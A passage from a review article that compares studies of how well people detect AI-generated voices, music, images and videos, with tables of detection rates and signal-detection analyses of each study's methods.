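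It is hard to tell how much this cleaning mattered. Barrington and colleagues used the same cloning tool without it, and their listeners had a d′ of about 0.73, but many of their speakers were improvising. In their small follow-up with scripted clips, median accuracy was 56.7%, not far above the 52% implied by the percentages for clones in Lavan and colleagues' second experiment. Reading aloud could therefore account for most of the difference between the two studies. Warren and colleagues also found that breaths can mislead listeners, so leaving them in might have made some clones more convincing. To settle the question, a study would need to test the same clips with and without breaths.

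### Clones that sound more human than their sources

In *Voice "Cloning" is Style Transfer* (2026), Zhou, Bianchi and colleagues report that listeners rated cloned voices as more humanlike than the originals, which is close to the effect that Lavan and colleagues failed to find. Zhou's team recorded 86 people in the USA whose first language was not English, and cloned their voices with ElevenLabs V3 and two openly available models, Chatterbox and Coqui-XTTS. Then 177 Americans who spoke only English rated the original clips and the clones, in random order, on scales from 1 to 5. These listeners also rated the clones as warmer, more authoritative and more trustworthy. Average warmth, for example, was 2.8 for clones and 2.4 for originals. The differences held for each of the three models.

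Lavan and colleagues' speakers were mostly American and British, and the researchers had left out recordings with obvious reading mistakes, so a clone had little to improve on. The speakers in the newer study came from 22 first-language backgrounds, and many had strong accents. Their clones sounded much more like native English speakers and spoke slightly faster. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people's idea of a "humanlike" voice includes fluency and a standard accent, so a clone that adds both will score higher than its source. Consistent with this, Lavan and colleagues' British listeners rated British voices as more real than American ones.

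Listeners in the two studies also answered different questions. Zhou and colleagues deliberately left "humanlike" ambiguous and never asked listeners whether a clip was AI-generated. A rater can find a halting, heavily accented reader less "humanlike" without suspecting a machine, and some of Warren and colleagues' listeners treated an accent as evidence that the speaker was human. The higher ratings therefore show that a clone can make a better impression than the person it copies, but not that people would judge these clones to be human more often than the real speakers.

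Poor human recordings are another possible explanation. King blames them for most cases in which synthetic speech gets the higher rating, and these volunteers recorded themselves online. Zhou and colleagues think sound quality is unlikely to be the cause, because they checked every clip by hand and excluded misread sentences.

The same changes could make a clone less convincing as a particular person. Zhou and colleagues trained software to recognise 43 of the speakers by their voices. It correctly identified the speaker in 85% of the original clips, but in only 53% of the clones when it was trained and tested on those instead. The clones of different people sounded more alike than the people did. Someone who knows the speaker well might notice the missing accent, but the raters in this study couldn't because the speakers were strangers to them.

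### A test of 138 systems in 2026

In the follow-up to the 2021 game, Müller and Choong collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 players on fakes from 138 systems. Players correctly identified 71.2% of the fakes and 64.1% of the real clips. They caught 85.9% of the fakes from ASVspoof 5, a newer edition of the collection used in the first game, and 75.4% of those from an older family of systems that includes Tacotron 2. They caught only 65.9% of the fakes from systems that generate speech piece by piece, as chatbots generate text, and 61.3% of those from commercial services such as ElevenLabs. The last figure is almost the same as the 60.8% that Barrington and colleagues found.

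Between the two games, accuracy on fakes hardly changed (72.9% in 2021), but accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong conclude that people are no worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech but have become more sceptical of all recordings.

Their figures also point to a loss of sensitivity. Sensitivity (d′), calculated from the group averages, fell from about 1.2 to about 0.9. If players had only become more suspicious, they would also have labeled more of the fakes as fake. With their 2021 sensitivity and 2026 false alarm rate, they would have caught about 80% of the fakes, but they caught 71%.

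The extra suspicion is also unlikely to reflect a change in society. The real clips in the second game came from different collections, and some may have sounded stranger. In experiments by Lavan and colleagues, listeners accepted 81% of the human voices as real when the fakes were generic, but 62% of the same recordings when the fakes were clones. The researchers ran both experiments on one day in October 2024, so public trust in recordings had no time to change. People seem to become more suspicious of real voices when the fakes they hear alongside them are hard to tell from real speech. Better fakes in the second game could have had the same effect on its players, whatever they thought about recordings in daily life.

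The table compares the studies that report separate results for real and fake clips. The d′ values come from group averages, so they are slightly low.

| Study | Fakes | Fakes caught | Real clips called fake | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | 13 systems from 2019 | 72.9% | 27.3% | 1.2 |
| Mai and colleagues | VITS | 73.0% | 32.2% | 1.1 |
| Lavan and colleagues, first experiment | ElevenLabs generic voices | 59% | 19% | 1.1 |
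| Müller and Choong | All 138 systems | 71.2% | 35.9% | 0.9 |
| Barrington and colleagues | ElevenLabs clones | 60.8% | 32.6% | 0.7 |
| Müller and Choong | Commercial systems only | 61.3% | 35.9% | 0.6 |
| Lavan and colleagues, second experiment | ElevenLabs clones, cleaned | 42% | 38% | 0.1 |

The players in both games chose to take part and got feedback after every clip, so a typical listener would probably do somewhat worse. In the 2026 game, accuracy was 67.0% in a player's first five rounds and 71.0% for those who had played more than 15 rounds. In 2021, native English speakers had a clear advantage and older players did worse, but neither was true in 2026.

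### Generated music

Listeners also do poorly with music, but the most widely quoted figure exaggerates how poorly. In October 2025, the polling company Ipsos played three tracks, two of them fully AI-generated, to 9,000 people in eight countries for the streaming service Deezer. Deezer (2025) announced that 97% of people "couldn't tell the difference" between AI-generated and human-made music.

In *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music*, an article for The Verge, O'Brien explains that participants passed only if they classified all three tracks correctly. The 97% who failed therefore include people who got two of the three right. Random guessing would produce a failure rate of 87.5%, since a guesser would get all three right only one time in eight.

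A pass rate of 3% is well below the 12.5% expected from coin tosses, and with 9,000 participants, chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap. A strong truth bias could explain it. Suppose people can't hear any difference and call each track real 80% of the time. The probability of classifying both AI tracks and the human one correctly is then 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 3%. The same people would be right about 40% of individual tracks. O'Brien played the tracks to ten people, who were right 43% of the time, but that sample is too small to confirm the explanation.

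Three tracks are also too few to represent music in general. All were rock, and the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025). Several of O'Brien's listeners answered "real" for one song because it seemed so obviously AI-generated that they thought it must be a trap. With so few tracks, such a reaction to one song could change the result considerably.

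*Echoes of Humanity* (2025) describes a better test, in which people heard a human-made song and an AI-generated song and had to pick the AI one. When the researchers paired songs at random, listeners did no better than guessing. Scientific American reports a score of 53% for these pairs and a different result for pairs in a similar style. Random pairs are probably harder because the songs also differ in genre, instruments and recording quality, which can hide the differences caused by AI generation.

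## How well can viewers tell a generated image from a photograph?

Scores on still images vary about as widely as scores on voices. Visitors to a public website were right about 75% of the time with pictures from 2024 generators, while volunteers shown hand-picked pictures from a 2025 generator were right 54% of the time. Part of that gap is due to newer generators, and the rest depends on which fakes and real photographs the researchers chose and on what the pictures show.

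### Faces from older generators

Much of the early work used faces. In *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, Nightingale and Farid (2022) used 400 faces generated with StyleGAN2, the network that Frank and colleagues also used, and 400 photographs of similar-looking people. Each of 315 participants judged 128 of the faces, and they were right 48.2% of the time. White faces were the hardest to classify. A second group, which got some training and was told the answer after every face, was right 59% of the time.

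In *AI Hyperrealism*, Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) found that generated White faces were more convincing than photographs of real ones. They showed 100 generated and 100 real White faces from the earlier set to 124 White adults, who judged 66% of the generated faces to be human but only 51% of the real ones. When the researchers reanalysed the earlier data, the effect appeared only for White faces. They suggest this is because the generator had learned mostly from photographs of White people.

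These participants caught 34% of the fakes and called 49% of the real faces fake, which gives a d′ of about −0.4. The negative value means that they picked up on a real difference between the two kinds of face but misinterpreted it, rather than seeing no difference at all. For example, generated faces tend to be close to average, and people seem to take that as a sign of a real person. This leaves room for improvement, and Yildirim (2026) reports in *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery* that a training method from the Australian National University brought some people close to perfect accuracy on faces.

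Participants in the experiment by Ivory and colleagues accepted the real faces as genuine far more often than the Firefly ones, so not all generated faces are hyperrealistic.

*Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) pooled 36 studies of still faces with 13,197 participants. Average accuracy was 56.1%, which is above chance, and people did better on real faces than on fake ones. In experiments that tried to improve detection, accuracy was 62.2%. Results varied a great deal between studies, so the 56.1% average doesn't predict how well people would do with any particular generator.

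TechSpot describes an Australian test of 125 people in which ordinary participants scored slightly above chance. The 36 "super recognizers" in the test, who have exceptional memory for faces, scored only slightly higher.

### A public test with 50,000 visitors

*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on images, which ran on a website where anyone could test themselves. Between February and August 2024, 50,444 visitors made 749,828 judgements on 1,083 images, some of which the researchers added or dropped during the experiment. The main results come from 539,749 judgements on 149 real photographs and 450 images made with the diffusion models Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion. The researchers had generated over 3,000 candidates and kept ones that did not look artificial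 at first glance.

Visitors correctly identified 76% of the AI-generated images and 74% of the photographs, which gives a d′ of about 1.3. Both percentages exclude the images that more than 90% of visitors got right, 68 of them fake and 4 real. Including those images would raise the 76% by two or three points.

These people had chosen to visit a site about detecting fakes, and they started out suspicious, calling 63% of the images fake. This bias weakened after a few images. Participants in the news-feed study by Cooke and colleagues were instead biased toward answering "real".

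Of the 15,205 visitors who judged at least ten images, 34% got nine or ten of the first ten right, compared with about 1% expected from guessing. Luck can't explain a gap that large, though a few visitors may have had prior practice.

Kamali and colleagues sorted the images by scene complexity. They expected more complex scenes to give the generator more chances to make mistakes.

| Scene | AI images recognised | Photographs recognised | Approximate d′ |
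|---|---|---|---|
| Portrait | 72.7% | 71.1% | 1.2 |
| One person, full body | 77.2% | 75.5% | 1.4 |
| Posed group | 76.2% | 76.7% | 1.4 |
| Candid group | 73.4% | 74.8% | 1.3 |

Portraits were the hardest to judge, as predicted. Kamali and colleagues point to their blurred backgrounds and simple poses, and to the retouching that makes many real portraits look artificial. But AI-generated candid groups were almost as hard as AI-generated portraits, so accuracy doesn't rise steadily with complexity, although the researchers' summary implies that it does. The difference between portraits and more complex scenes may be larger than these results show, because the study excluded easy images. The researchers found it hard to generate anything other than portraits without visible flaws, so the 68 fakes they left out were probably mostly more complex scenes.

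### The flaws that give an image away

Kamali and colleagues divide the flaws in generated images, known as artefacts, into five kinds. They looked for these flaws in the 218 images that fewer than 80% of visitors got right. They also used a language model, GPT-3.5, to sort 34,675 comments in which visitors explained why they thought an image was AI-generated.

| Kind of flaw | Examples | Hard images with the flaw | Comments mentioning it |
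|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomical | Extra fingers, an overlong neck, overlapping teeth | 51% | 61% |
| Stylistic | Waxy skin, cinematic lighting, people who seem pasted in | 39% | 30% |
| Functional | Slack guitar strings, a strap that merges into a jacket, garbled text | 59% | 21% |
| Physical | Shadows in different directions, a reflection that doesn't match | 9% | 15% |
| Sociocultural | Swimsuits at a funeral, a uniform with the wrong hat | 6% | 4% |

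Functional flaws were the most common in the hard images, yet visitors rarely mentioned them. People may overlook them because they tend to be in the background or in small details such as buttons. However, visitors also commented on images outside the 218 hard ones. Glaring anatomical errors would have made an image easy to identify, so they would appear in the comments but not in the third column. The difference between the two columns is therefore probably exaggerated.

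The number of flaws in a generated image matters less than how visible they are. Only 38% of visitors spotted a generated image that had a malformed hand, an oddly shaped table and a face that was too soft, while 84% spotted one whose only flaw was deformed fingers on three students.

Viewers were more accurate when they had more time. After the first five images, the website gave each visitor a random time limit for every picture. With one second, visitors recognised 72% of both the fakes and the photographs, and with five seconds they recognised 77% of each. Beyond that, accuracy stopped improving for photographs but rose to 82% for fakes at 20 seconds. Viewers did no better than guessing on 43% of the AI images at one second, compared with 17% at 20 seconds. The paper also describes these as images that people recognised less often than chance, but that is hard to reconcile with an average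 of 72%. Between one second and unlimited time, accuracy rose most for images with functional flaws, by 18 points, compared with 11 points for those with anatomical or stylistic flaws.

A viewer can search a still picture for as long as it stays on the screen, but replaying a voice clip did not help listeners in the study by Mai and colleagues. Ivory and colleagues found that people judged faces more accurately than voices, even though each face appeared for only 2.75 seconds. A longer look might have widened that gap, although a close-up of a face has few background details to search.

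Only a randomised time limit can show how viewing time affects accuracy. When viewers choose how long to look, they spend longer on difficult images, and slower answers can be either more or less accurate. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), viewers took about seven seconds per image on average, and slower answers were more accurate. In a 2026 experiment on photographs used as legal evidence, accuracy fell from 72% for the fastest fifth of answers to 61% for the slowest fifth, which took about two minutes each.

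Lists of telltale flaws also go out of date. CBS News' *Can you spot an AI image?* (2026) cites an expert who said that distorted fingers, unnatural eyes and similar signs have largely disappeared. Kamali and colleagues catalogued the flaws of generators from early 2024.

### How much hand-picking matters

A generator gives a different picture each time it runs, even with the same prompt. To see how much their own selection had made their AI images harder to detect, Kamali and colleagues took 39 of them, covering the whole range of difficulty, and generated at least 11 new ones from each prompt. They put all 482 new images on the website. The original was harder to detect than 84% of the new images. For 35 of the 39 prompts it was harder than the average new image, but for only 18 was it harder than every new image.

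The effect was largest for the most convincing pictures. Visitors caught the new images 31 percentage points more often than originals they had caught only 30–50% of the time, while the difference was 4 points for originals they had caught more than 80% of the time. Some of the 31 points would have appeared even if the researchers had picked their originals at random, because they grouped the originals by how well each had fooled people, and an unusually convincing picture will usually be better than the next few from the same prompt. But someone who wants to deceive people can exploit that variation too by generating a dozen pictures and using the best.

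Pavão took about 60 photographs of men and women from a large collection of captioned web images and used their captions as prompts for Midjourney v7. He ran each prompt several times and kept the most realistic results. The test set had 120 images, and 165 people played 233 rounds of 20 images each. They correctly identified 51.8% of the AI images and 55.8% of the photographs, which gives a d′ of about 0.2. Pavão recruited mainly through personal and professional networks, so his players were probably more familiar with AI than most people.

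Kamali and colleagues also picked their fakes by hand, yet their visitors did far better than Pavão's viewers. One likely reason is that Pavão used Midjourney v7, which is newer than the versions Kamali's team used. Another is that Kamali's team chose pictures to illustrate each kind of artefact, whereas Pavão chose only the most convincing. The photographs may also have mattered, because Pavão's fakes had the same captions as his real images, so viewers could not rely on one group showing more unusual scenes.

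### Why portraits are easy in one study and hard in another

In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues analysed about 287,000 judgements by more than 12,500 players of Microsoft's online game "Real or Not Quiz". Players were right 62% of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.6 if they favoured neither answer. PetaPixel's 2025 headline, *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images from Real*, is misleading because 62% is the share of judgements that were correct, not the share of people who can recognise AI images.

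Players were most accurate on portraits and struggled with natural and urban landscapes. They scored 65% on AI-generated portraits and 59% on natural scenes, according to the Particle.news digest *Humans Identify AI Images With Just 62% Accuracy, Study Shows*. Cooke and colleagues instead found that faces were the hardest subject and landscapes the easiest.

The result from Kamali and colleagues conflicts with neither position, because they compared portraits with other pictures of people and had no landscapes. A portrait can be harder to judge than a full-body picture, which also shows hands, clothes and a setting, but easier than a landscape, where nobody knows exactly where each tree should be.

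Microsoft's game and the news-feed study probably disagree mostly because they used different generators. All the fake faces in the news feed came from generative adversarial networks, which can produce very convincing headshots when trained only on face photographs. Cooke and colleagues adjusted for the type of model, but the set had no faces from diffusion models, so the adjustment couldn't show how well people would have detected them. TechSpot reports that Microsoft took its images from stock photo libraries and various AI models. If most of its generated portraits came from diffusion models that work from a text prompt, players could have looked for the waxy skin and cinematic lighting that Kamali and colleagues found in such pictures.

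Results for people and for scenery also depend heavily on the generator. Högemann, Betke and Thomas showed 104 people 25 real and 25 AI-generated pictures of landscapes, buildings and interiors. Participants identified 63.7% of the AI-generated pictures overall, but only 29% of those from FLUX.1-dev. For portraits, results range from 54% in Pavão's study, which used casual pictures of people from Midjourney v7, to about 72% in Kamali and colleagues' study. Both differences are much larger than the six-point gap between portraits and natural scenes in Microsoft's game.

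The choice of real photographs can also affect the scores. Stock photographs are often retouched and carefully lit, so viewers may mistake them for generated images. Stock portraits are especially likely to be misjudged this way, so the choice of photo library could have made portraits harder in Microsoft's game, yet players still did best on them. Each study tested people on one mixture of generators and photographs, so neither shows that faces are inherently easy or hard to judge.

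### Newer generators

Das compared older and newer image generators in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI. US adults identified images from early Midjourney models as AI-generated about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time.

Taken literally, 71% and 54% are hit rates, the shares of generated images that people correctly called fake. Das calls 54% close to chance, but a 54% hit rate is close to chance only if people also call about half of real photographs fake. If they called 30% of photographs fake in both cases, d′ would have fallen from about 1.1 to 0.6, and people could still tell generated images from photographs to some extent. If the figures are instead overall accuracy, and people were no more inclined to answer "fake" than "real", d′ fell from about 1.1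 to 0.2, and they could barely do so. The decline is large on both readings.

Older results don't all fit a steady decline in detection. *Seeing is not always believing* (2023) reports that people recognised 66.9% of real photographs and took 44.2% of AI images for real, a d′ of about 0.6. The visitors whom Kamali and colleagues tested a year later, with newer generators, had more than twice that sensitivity. Comparing different studies therefore can't show how fast detection is getting harder, because the people and the pictures change along with the generators.

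*Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) tested six generators on the same task, using the kinds of photographs people submit in small disputes, such as pictures of dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. The researchers collected 200 real photographs, leaving out professional shots with perfect lighting. The language model GPT-4o described each photograph, and each generator produced one picture from each description, with no hand-picking. Each of 136 volunteers without forensic training judged 10 real and 10 synthetic images. They could not zoom in, but they could answer "unsure", which they did 5.4% of the time.

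Excluding unsure answers, the volunteers were right 64.8% of the time. They called 35.8% of the real photographs synthetic. Their hit rates varied widely between generators, and the last column compares each one with that 35.8%.

| Generator | Fakes caught | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% | 1.8 |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1% | 1.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62.4% | 0.7 |
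| GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5% | 0.4 |
| Flux-2-Max | 51.0% | 0.4 |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 48.5% | 0.3 |

Viewers correctly identified 48.5% of Gemini-3-Pro-Image images as generated and mistook 35.8% of photographs for generated images (the false alarm rate). With roughly 220 judgements per generator, a gap of nearly 13 points is unlikely to be luck. On a test with equal numbers of photographs and Gemini images, these rates would give an accuracy of about 56%. Tan and colleagues describe the scores for Gemini-3-Pro-Image and Flux-2-Max as indistinguishable from chance because they are close to 50%, but here too the right comparison is with the false alarm rate.

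The mixture of generators may have affected even that estimate. In the voice experiments by Lavan and colleagues, listeners grew more suspicious of human recordings when all the fakes were hard to detect. Here, the obvious fakes from Qwen-Image-Plus may have made subtler ones seem real by comparison. Viewers who saw only Gemini images and photographs might have caught more of the fakes but also mistaken more photographs for fakes.

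Hand-picked forgeries would also be harder to catch than the table suggests.

The subject of the picture affected how often volunteers called it fake more than how well they could tell real from fake. They called 51.3% of real receipts fake and missed 29.1% of the generated ones. For damaged electronics, they called 31.2% of the real photographs fake and missed 43.1% of the generated ones. Sensitivity (d′) was about 0.5 for receipts and 0.7 for electronics, so volunteers were not much worse at judging receipts. They may have called more receipts fake because they had learned that generators garble text. In a real dispute, this bias would lead people to doubt honest customers' receipts.

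Confidence partly predicted accuracy. Volunteers were right about 30% of the time when they rated their confidence at 2 out of 7, and 82% of the time when they rated it at 7. Tan and colleagues call this confidence well calibrated, but the average rating was 5.18, which by their conversion formula implies an accuracy of about 85%, twenty points above the actual figure. The Australian participants were also overconfident when judging faces. The Nation (2026) reports that in the spring 2026 Yale Youth Poll, most Americans were highly confident that they could identify AI-generated images and videos.

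Viewers in the legal evidence study had a d′ of 0.3 to 0.4 on the three strongest image generators, slightly lower than the d′ of about 0.6 that players in the 2026 game by Müller and Choong had on commercial voice services. The two groups had different tasks, and the players got feedback after every clip, so the difference is too small to show that generated images have become harder to detect than generated voices. It does make the advantage for faces in the experiment by Ivory and colleagues seem less secure, since participants might have lost much of it with a stronger image generator than Firefly. Results from pictures of dented cars can't confirm this, because viewers may notice different things in a face.

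## Is a fake video easier to catch than a fake image or a fake voice?

Older deepfake videos were often easier to catch than fake images or voices. In tests of lip-synced political speeches, people did better on video with sound than on sound alone or silent video. They have shown little of that advantage in tests of clips generated from scratch by Veo 3, Sora 2 and similar models, although researchers have mostly played those clips without sound. When half the clips were real, viewers were right about 57% to 66% of the time, which is close to their accuracy on recent images and cloned voices.

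### What movement and sound add

Unlike a still image, a video has to keep details such as faces, shirt patterns and shadows consistent from frame to frame. A generator can fail at this even if every frame looks fine on its own. Viewers can miss such a flaw more easily than a malformed hand in a photograph, because it may last only a moment. If the video has sound, they can also check whether the lips match the words.

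Mismatched lips can give a fake video away, but viewers catch far fewer fakes when the forger has also redrawn the mouth to match the new speech. *Lip-Focused Audio-Visual Consistency Detects Speech Content Manipulation beyond Coarse Synchronization* (2026) includes a test with ten viewers. They caught 87–88% of clips that had only their speech replaced, and called only 8% of real clips fake. When the program Wav2Lip had also redrawn the mouth, they caught 35–37%, and their ability to tell fake from real (d′) fell from about 2.5 to 1.0.

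*What I See is What I Hear* (Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) tested 80 people in person, 31 hearing and 49 deaf or hard of hearing. Each person watched 30 clips, half of them fake, of American politicians and newscasters talking. The hearing viewers caught 87.1% of the fakes and called 11.2% of the real clips fake, which gives a d′ of 2.35. That is far above the values for voices and images, but these viewers could replay each clip and had to explain every answer to a researcher. The fakes were made with open-source programs available in early 2025.

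Across all the groups, people mentioned the match between speech and lips in about 31% of their explanations. When they did, they correctly judged 87% of the fakes and 86% of the real clips. When they mentioned badly blended edges, such as a face that looked pasted on, they correctly judged 98% of the fakes but only 36% of the real clips, because a bad edge is a reason to answer "fake". Lip movements can support either answer, so accuracy when people mentioned them is more informative.

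Viewers mentioned lips and speech more often when the voice came from text-to-speech (45% of trials) than from voice conversion (29%). Pasternak and colleagues think this is because voice conversion keeps the timing of the original speech, so the new voice still matches the lip movements.

### Political speeches as text, sound and video

In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) ran five experiments with 2,215 people, registering their hypotheses and analyses in advance. Most of the material was 32 short speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump, half of them fabricated. For the first experiment's fakes, voice actors read invented scripts and a lip-sync program matched the presidents' mouths to the words. Participants knew that half the speeches were fake and learned the correct answer after each one.

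In the third experiment, the researchers replaced the actors with text-to-speech trained on the presidents' voices. They also touched up the faces, and they no longer gave participants feedback or told them the share of fakes.

| Format | Accuracy with voice actors (501 people) | Accuracy with synthetic speech (1,006 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% | 58% |
| Silent video with subtitles | 69% | 62% |
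| Sound only | 81% | 65% |
| Video with sound | 86% | 74% |

People were 12 points more accurate with sound than with silent video when actors did the voices, but only 3 points more accurate when the speech was synthetic. An actor doing an impression has a human voice, so the 81% mostly measures how well people know two of the most familiar voices in the USA. It isn't evidence that people are good at detecting synthetic speech.

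Other things also changed between these experiments, so a third group of 302 people offers a cleaner comparison. They watched fake videos of the same speeches and caught 83% of those voiced by an actor and 72% of those with synthetic speech. They correctly judged 86% of the real videos to be real.

Video with sound scored highest in both columns, which could simply mean that two sources of evidence are better than one. Signal detection theory predicts how much better. If the flaws in the picture and the flaws in the voice are independent, and people combine them perfectly, then:

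d′(both)² = d′(picture)² + d′(sound)²

Accuracies of 62% and 65% correspond to d′ values of 0.61 and 0.77 for unbiased viewers. Combining them gives a d′ of 0.98, or a predicted accuracy of 69%, but people who saw and heard the synthetic speeches scored 74%. With the voice actors, the predicted accuracy was 84% and the actual accuracy was 86%. The extra five points with synthetic speech suggest that viewers gained something from comparing lips with voice. The calculation is rough because it uses group averages. The true prediction should also be somewhat lower than 69%, because viewers got the words in both formats and the two sources therefore overlapped.

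Groh and colleagues also varied the number of fakes in the third experiment, giving some people 4 fakes out of 20 speeches and others 16. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people who got 16 fakes were less inclined to answer "fake". The researchers suggest that people don't expect so many fakes, so they hesitate to keep giving that answer.

In the fifth experiment, 200 people wrote down what came to mind, without being told that any speech might be fake. They expressed suspicion about 32.4% of the fake videos with sound and 6% of the real ones. For sound alone, the figures were 13.0% and 8.6%, so a synthetic voice aroused little more suspicion than a genuine one. For silent fake videos, the figure was about 18%. Video may therefore help people notice fakes even more when they aren't looking for them than when they are, though participants still expressed no suspicion about roughly two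 thirds of the fake videos with sound.

These results depend heavily on who was speaking. Viewers knew the presidents' voices, mannerisms and politics, none of which would help them with a stranger. What a speaker says can also reveal a fake. In the second experiment, 97% of answers were correct for two older deepfakes of Trump, one of which showed him announcing the eradication of AIDS. Content can mislead people too. The real video that people most often mistook for a fake showed Barack Obama talking privately to Dmitry Medvedev near an open microphone. The speakers also faced the camera, which is the easiest position for a lip-sync program.

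### One false channel or two

The fake speeches had both a fake voice and fake mouth movements. In the fourth experiment, Groh and colleagues used only genuine footage, with the president's own voice in some clips and an actor reading the same words in others. The 206 participants judged whose voice they heard.

From sound alone, people caught the actor 85% of the time and mistook the president for an actor 24% of the time. When they also saw the footage, those rates fell to 75% and 16%. Sensitivity was about 1.7 in both cases, but people went from favouring "actor" to favouring "president" equally strongly. The genuine picture made them more likely to accept either voice as the president's, without helping them tell the two apart. Cooke and colleagues similarly found that genuine soundtracks made synthetic pictures more convincing.

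But a clip with one false channel isn't always harder to catch than one with two. Pasternak and colleagues found that hearing viewers caught 90.3% of fakes with only false sound, 85.5% of those with only a false picture, and 87.1% of those with both. Each viewer saw just two clips with only false sound, so these small differences could be due to chance. Deaf participants caught 41.2% of the sound-only fakes, which are almost genuine videos to someone who can't hear the voice. That was not much more than the 33.3% of real clips that they called fake. When the picture was false as well, they caught 85.0%.

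The tools used to make a fake video may matter more than whether one or both of its sound and picture are fake. In *BabelFake* (2026), no voice-cloning method was consistently more deceptive than the others across different face-swapping and lip-syncing methods.

An older study, *Unmasking Illusions* by Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2024), used 40 clips from FakeAVCeleb, the celebrity collection from which Warren and colleagues took some of their voices. Its 110 participants were right 65.6% of the time. They watched all the clips twice and learned the answer after each one, and their accuracy rose from 63.3% on the first viewing to 68.0% on the second. Warren and colleagues' listeners did better on voices alone, but 8 of the 20 fake videos in *Unmasking Illusions* had genuine sound.

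When people called a clip fake, they said the picture was fake in about 76% of cases and the sound in about 63%. The true shares among the fakes were 80% and 60%. These totals hardly support Hashmi and colleagues' conclusion that viewers tend to blame the picture.

### People against algorithms on older videos

Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is this real?*, compared how well people and software detect fake still images of faces and fake videos. In the image test, 2,203 students each rated 200 faces, half of them generated with StyleGAN2. Another 1,901 students each rated 70 ten-second videos of people talking, half of them fake. About half of this second group watched the videos muted.

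| | Still faces | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes people caught | 31% | 50% |
| Real items people called fake | 33% | 25% |
| People's overall accuracy | 49% | 63% |
| People's AUC | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy of the better algorithm | 97% | 49% |
| Accuracy of the other algorithm | 79% | 39% |

People beat both algorithms on video mainly because the algorithms did badly. The better one labelled 83% of the fake videos as fake, but it also labelled 86% of the real ones as fake. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues avoided software trained on this collection of videos because they wanted to see how well existing detectors performed on unfamiliar material. A detector trained on similar videos might well have beaten the students.

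The videos were also old, coming from the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a 2020 collection whose fakes are mostly face swaps. StyleGAN2 dates from the same year, so the faces and videos are similar in age, but the researchers selected them differently. They removed generated faces with visible artefacts, while they chose videos for qualities such as good lighting and a steady position in front of the camera. Some of the advantage for video may therefore come from leaving obvious fakes in. The researchers also excluded videos with replaced sound, so even students who heard the soundtrack had only a fake face to detect.

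People who thought more analytically, were in a less positive mood or used technology more confidently judged the videos slightly better, but none of these traits predicted performance on faces. The researchers measured analytical thinking with seven puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Someone who solved all seven would be expected to have an AUC only about 0.04 higher than someone who solved none. Groh and colleagues used three such puzzles and found that each correct answer was associated with 2.1 points more accuracy on the political speeches. This agreement makes the link between analytical thinking and detection more credible, but the link is too weak to identify people who can be trusted to spot fakes.

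### Combining cues

In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, Chen and Goh had 195 people aged 21 to 40 each judge four videos of public figures, two real and two fake. After each video, participants ticked the cues that influenced them. The cues were visual, audio or knowledge-based, and the knowledge-based ones included intuition and outside sources as well as what people knew about the speaker. Participants accepted 79% of the real videos and caught 72% of the fakes, a d′ of about 1.4. Most said they used all three kinds of cue.

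| Cues used | Fakes caught | Real videos accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Visual and knowledge | 95% of 39 | 50% of 18 |
| Audio and knowledge | 60% of 10 | 88% of 25 |
| Visual and audio | 44% of 9 | 83% of 18 |
| All three | 71% of 312 | 82% of 294 |

People who combined what they saw with what they knew caught the most fakes, but they also rejected half of the real videos. Their d′, a measure of how well they told real from fake, was about 1.6, compared with 1.5 for people who used all three kinds of cue. The combinations are linked more to which answer people gave than to how well they told real from fake. People also ticked the boxes for their cues after deciding, so someone who had noticed an odd face would naturally answer "fake" and then tick a visual cue.

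Chen and Goh also list an accuracy for each cue, such as 84% for facial appearance and 69% for the voice on fake videos. These percentages match the share of trials in which people ticked each cue (327 of 390 is 84%, and 271 of 390 is 69%), and the same is true of all nine cues for both real and fake videos. So they seem to show how often people used a cue, not how often they were right when they used it. If so, people cited appearance more often for fake videos than for real ones (84% against 78%) and the voice more often for real videos (81% against 69%).

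Participants were equally confident about real and fake videos, averaging 3.57 and 3.56 out of 5, even though they were less accurate on the fakes. Chen and Goh take this as a sign of overconfidence. They calculated the gap between each person's confidence and accuracy and found a larger one for fakes (0.32) than for real videos (0.24), but each person judged only two videos of each kind. When Chen and Goh pooled all the judgements, the gaps were nearly equal (0.14 and 0.13), so the evidence that viewers' confidence matched their accuracy less closely on fakes is weak.

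### Video generated from scratch

A face swap or lip-sync can leave a seam or mismatch where the altered part meets the real recording, but a fully generated clip has no such boundary. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds directly in *DF26*. Their fully generated clips were silent, lasted five seconds and showed one person speaking. They came from seven recent generators, including Veo 3.1 and Kling 3.0. Viewers caught 52.6% of these clips, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two collections made up largely of face swaps and talking faces.

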